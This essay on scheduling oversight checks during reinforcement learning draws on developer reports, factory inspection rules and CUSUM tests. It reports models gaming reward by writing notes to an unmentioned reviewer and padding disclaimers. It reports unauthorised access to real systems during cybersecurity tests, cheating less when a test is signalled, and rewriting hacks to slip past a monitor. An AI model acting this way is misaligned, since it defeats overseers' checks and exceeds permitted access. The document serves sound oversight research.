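OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, hallucination and personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company added sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These changes give people's judgement more influence, but they don't include a threshold, such as how many testers have to object before a launch stops.

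### What developers say they do in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company checks training environments for loopholes before a run and uses monitors to examine episodes during reinforcement learning. (An environment is a set of tasks together with the code or model that grades them.) Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of all environments before and during runs, with a person deciding what to do about each flagged one.

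Automated review is hard to avoid at this scale. *Reward Hacking*, a set of outside notes on the safety report for Mythos Preview, states that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with summarising tools. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions. A person who read 300 random episodes would have had a 14% chance of seeing any such attempt.

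Anthropic also tested a key part of its monitoring on realistic reward hacks. The monitoring detected about 90% of the hacks often enough for them to count as a severe issue. One hack it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. Similar exploits fooled the mathematics judges in the exposure study.

Signs of reward hacking have led to much closer review. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to raise a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environments. By spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all environment changes for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments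 in use, and the flagged ones each had to pass a new review before returning to training.

Reviewers caused some failures by dismissing correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A fault in the training code also gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of episodes, which risks teaching a model to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the error went unnoticed across three models, and argues that an earlier, smaller error of the same kind should have led Anthropic to rework its process. Checks on outputs alone could easily miss a fault like this.

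Anthropic monitored evaluations less closely than training. In July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. It has since deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them.

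Monitors that read a model's internal activity could eventually do more of the checking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's monitors of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Overseers who check only outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch less than before, even if they check just as often.

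Developers have also begun to let outsiders in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for problems that arise earlier in development. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access varies:

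- Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess models during training, evaluation and internal use, within agreed limits.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, can ask for redactions, and does not allow published results on models that it uses only internally.

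Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access after a similar pledge by Anthropic, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but agrees that it falls short of the promise. A six-week review of old transcripts may find problems that the company missed, but it can't replace regular checks on a run in progress.

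None of these documents gives the number of training steps between checks or a criterion for checking less often or stopping. They describe looking more closely only in response to something that has already happened, such as a flagged environment, signs of reward hacking or an incident.

### Rules from factory inspection

Manufacturers have used explicit rules of this kind for decades. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from each lot (a batch of items) and rejects the lot if the sample contains too many defects. MIL-STD-105, a US military standard that later civilian standards followed, sets out when the inspector may relax:

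| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| From normal to reduced inspection | Ten lots in a row pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and the responsible authority agrees |
| From reduced back to normal | One lot fails, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it |
| From normal to tightened | Two out of five consecutive lots fail |
| From tightened back to normal | Five lots in a row pass |

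Inspectors relax inspection only after ten good lots, but restore it after one bad lot. Under reduced inspection, they still sample every lot, but for a lot of 1,000 items the sample falls from the usual 80 items to 32.

Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a plan in 1943 for inspecting items that arrive one at a time. The inspector checks every item until, say, 100 in a row are good, and then checks a random one in ten. If one of those is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item. The inspector also replaces every defective item found. If defects occur independently at a constant rate, then on average no more than about 1.1% of the items that leave the factory are defective, whatever that rate is. This limit holds because few defects exist when the rate is low, and frequent defects keep the inspector checking every item nearly all the time.

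### Tests for continuous checking

Sequential tests are designed to keep false alarms rare even when an overseer checks often. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of evidence and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

Suppose a reader normally marks 2% of a healthy policy's outputs as suspicious, and the overseer wants to know if this rises to 4%. Each check covers 300 outputs, so the reader would expect 6 marks from a healthy policy and 12 after the rise. If x is the number of marks at the latest check, the total S changes by

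S_new = max(0, S_old + x − 8.67)

At 8.67 marks, 2% and 4% explain the data equally well. A higher count adds to the total and a lower one reduces it, but the total never goes below zero, so a long clean record doesn't offset later high counts. With the alarm set at 9.7, a healthy policy triggers a false alarm at most once per 1,000 checks on average.

If five checks produce 6, 7, 11, 13 and 12 marks, the CUSUM total after each check is 0, 0, 2.3, 6.7 and 10.0, and the alarm sounds at the fifth. A rule that judged each check separately would need a threshold of 16 marks to keep false alarms equally rare, so it would have missed the rise. For a policy that stays at 4%, the CUSUM takes three or four checks on average to raise the alarm, and the single-check rule takes six or seven.

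### When the process adapts to the inspection

These methods assume that the process doesn't respond to inspection. A factory machine produces more defects as it wears out, but not specifically the kinds that inspectors overlook, whereas training can increase the errors that overseers miss. The methods also require steady production, which training doesn't provide because every update changes the policy.

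Suppose a process inspected by Dodge's plan makes only good items under full inspection and only bad ones when the inspector samples one in ten. Each cycle starts with 100 good items, followed by an average of ten bad ones. The inspector catches the last of these, and the other nine get through. The share of defective items leaving the factory is then 9 out of 110, or 8.2%, more than seven times the plan's limit for a constant defect rate.

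Some models behave differently when they have reason to think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small test, which its author calls very tentative, of adding one line to a prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely changed. At those rates, an overseer who checked 300 of Fable 5.2's outputs would expect about 21 cases of cheating with the line in the prompt, compared with 102 without it.

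Anthropic has looked for the same effect in the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. An overseer can partly avoid the problem by sampling outputs at random from ordinary training rollouts after the policy has written them, so that nothing in the prompt marks them as a check.

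A process can also adapt without recognising a test, for instance if developers train against a monitor. Anthropic tried a version of this by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite reward hacks that the company's monitoring had reliably caught. After a single rewrite, all of them still counted as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe.

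Anthropic does not train directly against its monitors. When a monitor reveals a problem, the company builds a separate test that recreates the problem, uses that test to develop a fix, and trains on a third set of data. This keeps the monitor useful as an outside check, though its findings still influence training indirectly.

A CUSUM misses any exploit that the monitor or reader supplying its data misses. If hidden exploits spread while the share of marked outputs stays at 2%, the total will stay near zero indefinitely. Its false-alarm rate also depends on the normal rate of marks, which may drift as training harmlessly changes the policy's style.

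### Checks every 20 steps or every 200

How often an overseer needs to check depends mainly on how fast an exploit spreads. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues report that in every run that reached onset, except the one with the fixed layout, shortcut use rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. If that means percentage points, the rise averaged at least 0.4 points per step.

Suppose a reader marks 2% of outputs before onset as showing the shortcut. After onset, the share rises by 0.4 percentage points per step for 100 steps, then stays at 42%. The overseer reads 300 outputs at each check and raises an alarm if 16 or more are marked, which happens less than once in 2,000 checks with a healthy policy. Onset is equally likely at any point between two checks.

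A check just after onset will usually miss it, because a rise of one or two points is hard to tell from chance. Fifteen steps after onset, the share is 8%, and a check catches it about 97% of the time. The table compares this schedule with a less frequent one and with a schedule of small, frequent checks, where 5 marks out of 30 trigger the alarm.

| Schedule | Outputs read in 600 steps | Average delay after onset | Average share with the shortcut at the alarm |
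|---|---|---|---|
| 300 outputs every 20 steps | 9,000 | 18 steps | 9% |
| 300 outputs every 200 steps | 900 | 108 steps | 34% |
| 30 outputs every 20 steps | 900 | 43 steps | 19% |

With checks every 200 steps, the shortcut has finished rising by the time the alarm sounds in more than half of cases. Reading 30 outputs every 20 steps takes the same amount of reading as 300 every 200 steps, but raises the alarm 65 steps sooner. An overseer who must save effort should therefore read fewer outputs per check before checking less often, as factories do under reduced inspection. Small checks are poor at detecting a slight, steady rise, but a CUSUM can combine their results.

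The interval between checks also determines how much training is lost after an alarm. The last check before the alarm may have missed a problem that had just begun, so a cautious developer would go back two checks from the alarm. That discards 40 steps on the frequent schedule and 400 on the infrequent one.

Exploits can spread faster than in this example. One CHERRL shortcut went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps, so the whole rise could happen between two checks 20 steps apart. All of these figures also depend on the reader recognising the shortcut, which is much easier when the experimenters planted it.

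### When to return to full checking

Some events should end reduced checking immediately, even if every recent check was clean. The reasons come mostly from experiments described earlier.

| Event | Why the clean record no longer applies |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained scorer | It may accept different exploits. In the exposure study, fine-tuning a judge made it more accurate and easier to exploit. |
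| A patched loophole | The policy may move to another one. In two runs of the exposure study, this took 10 and 20 steps. |
| Harder prompts | Fewer honest answers earn reward, so an exploit has a larger advantage. |
| A larger model | It may find exploits that smaller models never did, as in the traffic simulator. |
| A changed training recipe | The learning rate, problem order and number of rollouts all affect onset. |
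| A jump in proxy reward | It may be real progress or an exploit spreading, and only a look at the outputs can tell which. |
| Outputs that address a grader nobody mentioned | The policy may be learning to please its scorer, as Anthropic suspected in February 2026. |
| A change to the monitor, or training that uses its verdicts | The measured rate of misses no longer holds. |

Full checking should also restart when the scorer changes. Three clean checks at 20-step intervals would not justify relaxing again, because they would end at step 60, before any of the CHERRL runs had reached onset. Reference runs with a similar recipe and known flaws are a better guide. Full checking should last at least until the step by which most of those runs had reached onset, and the interval after that should still be short enough to catch the fastest exploit among them.
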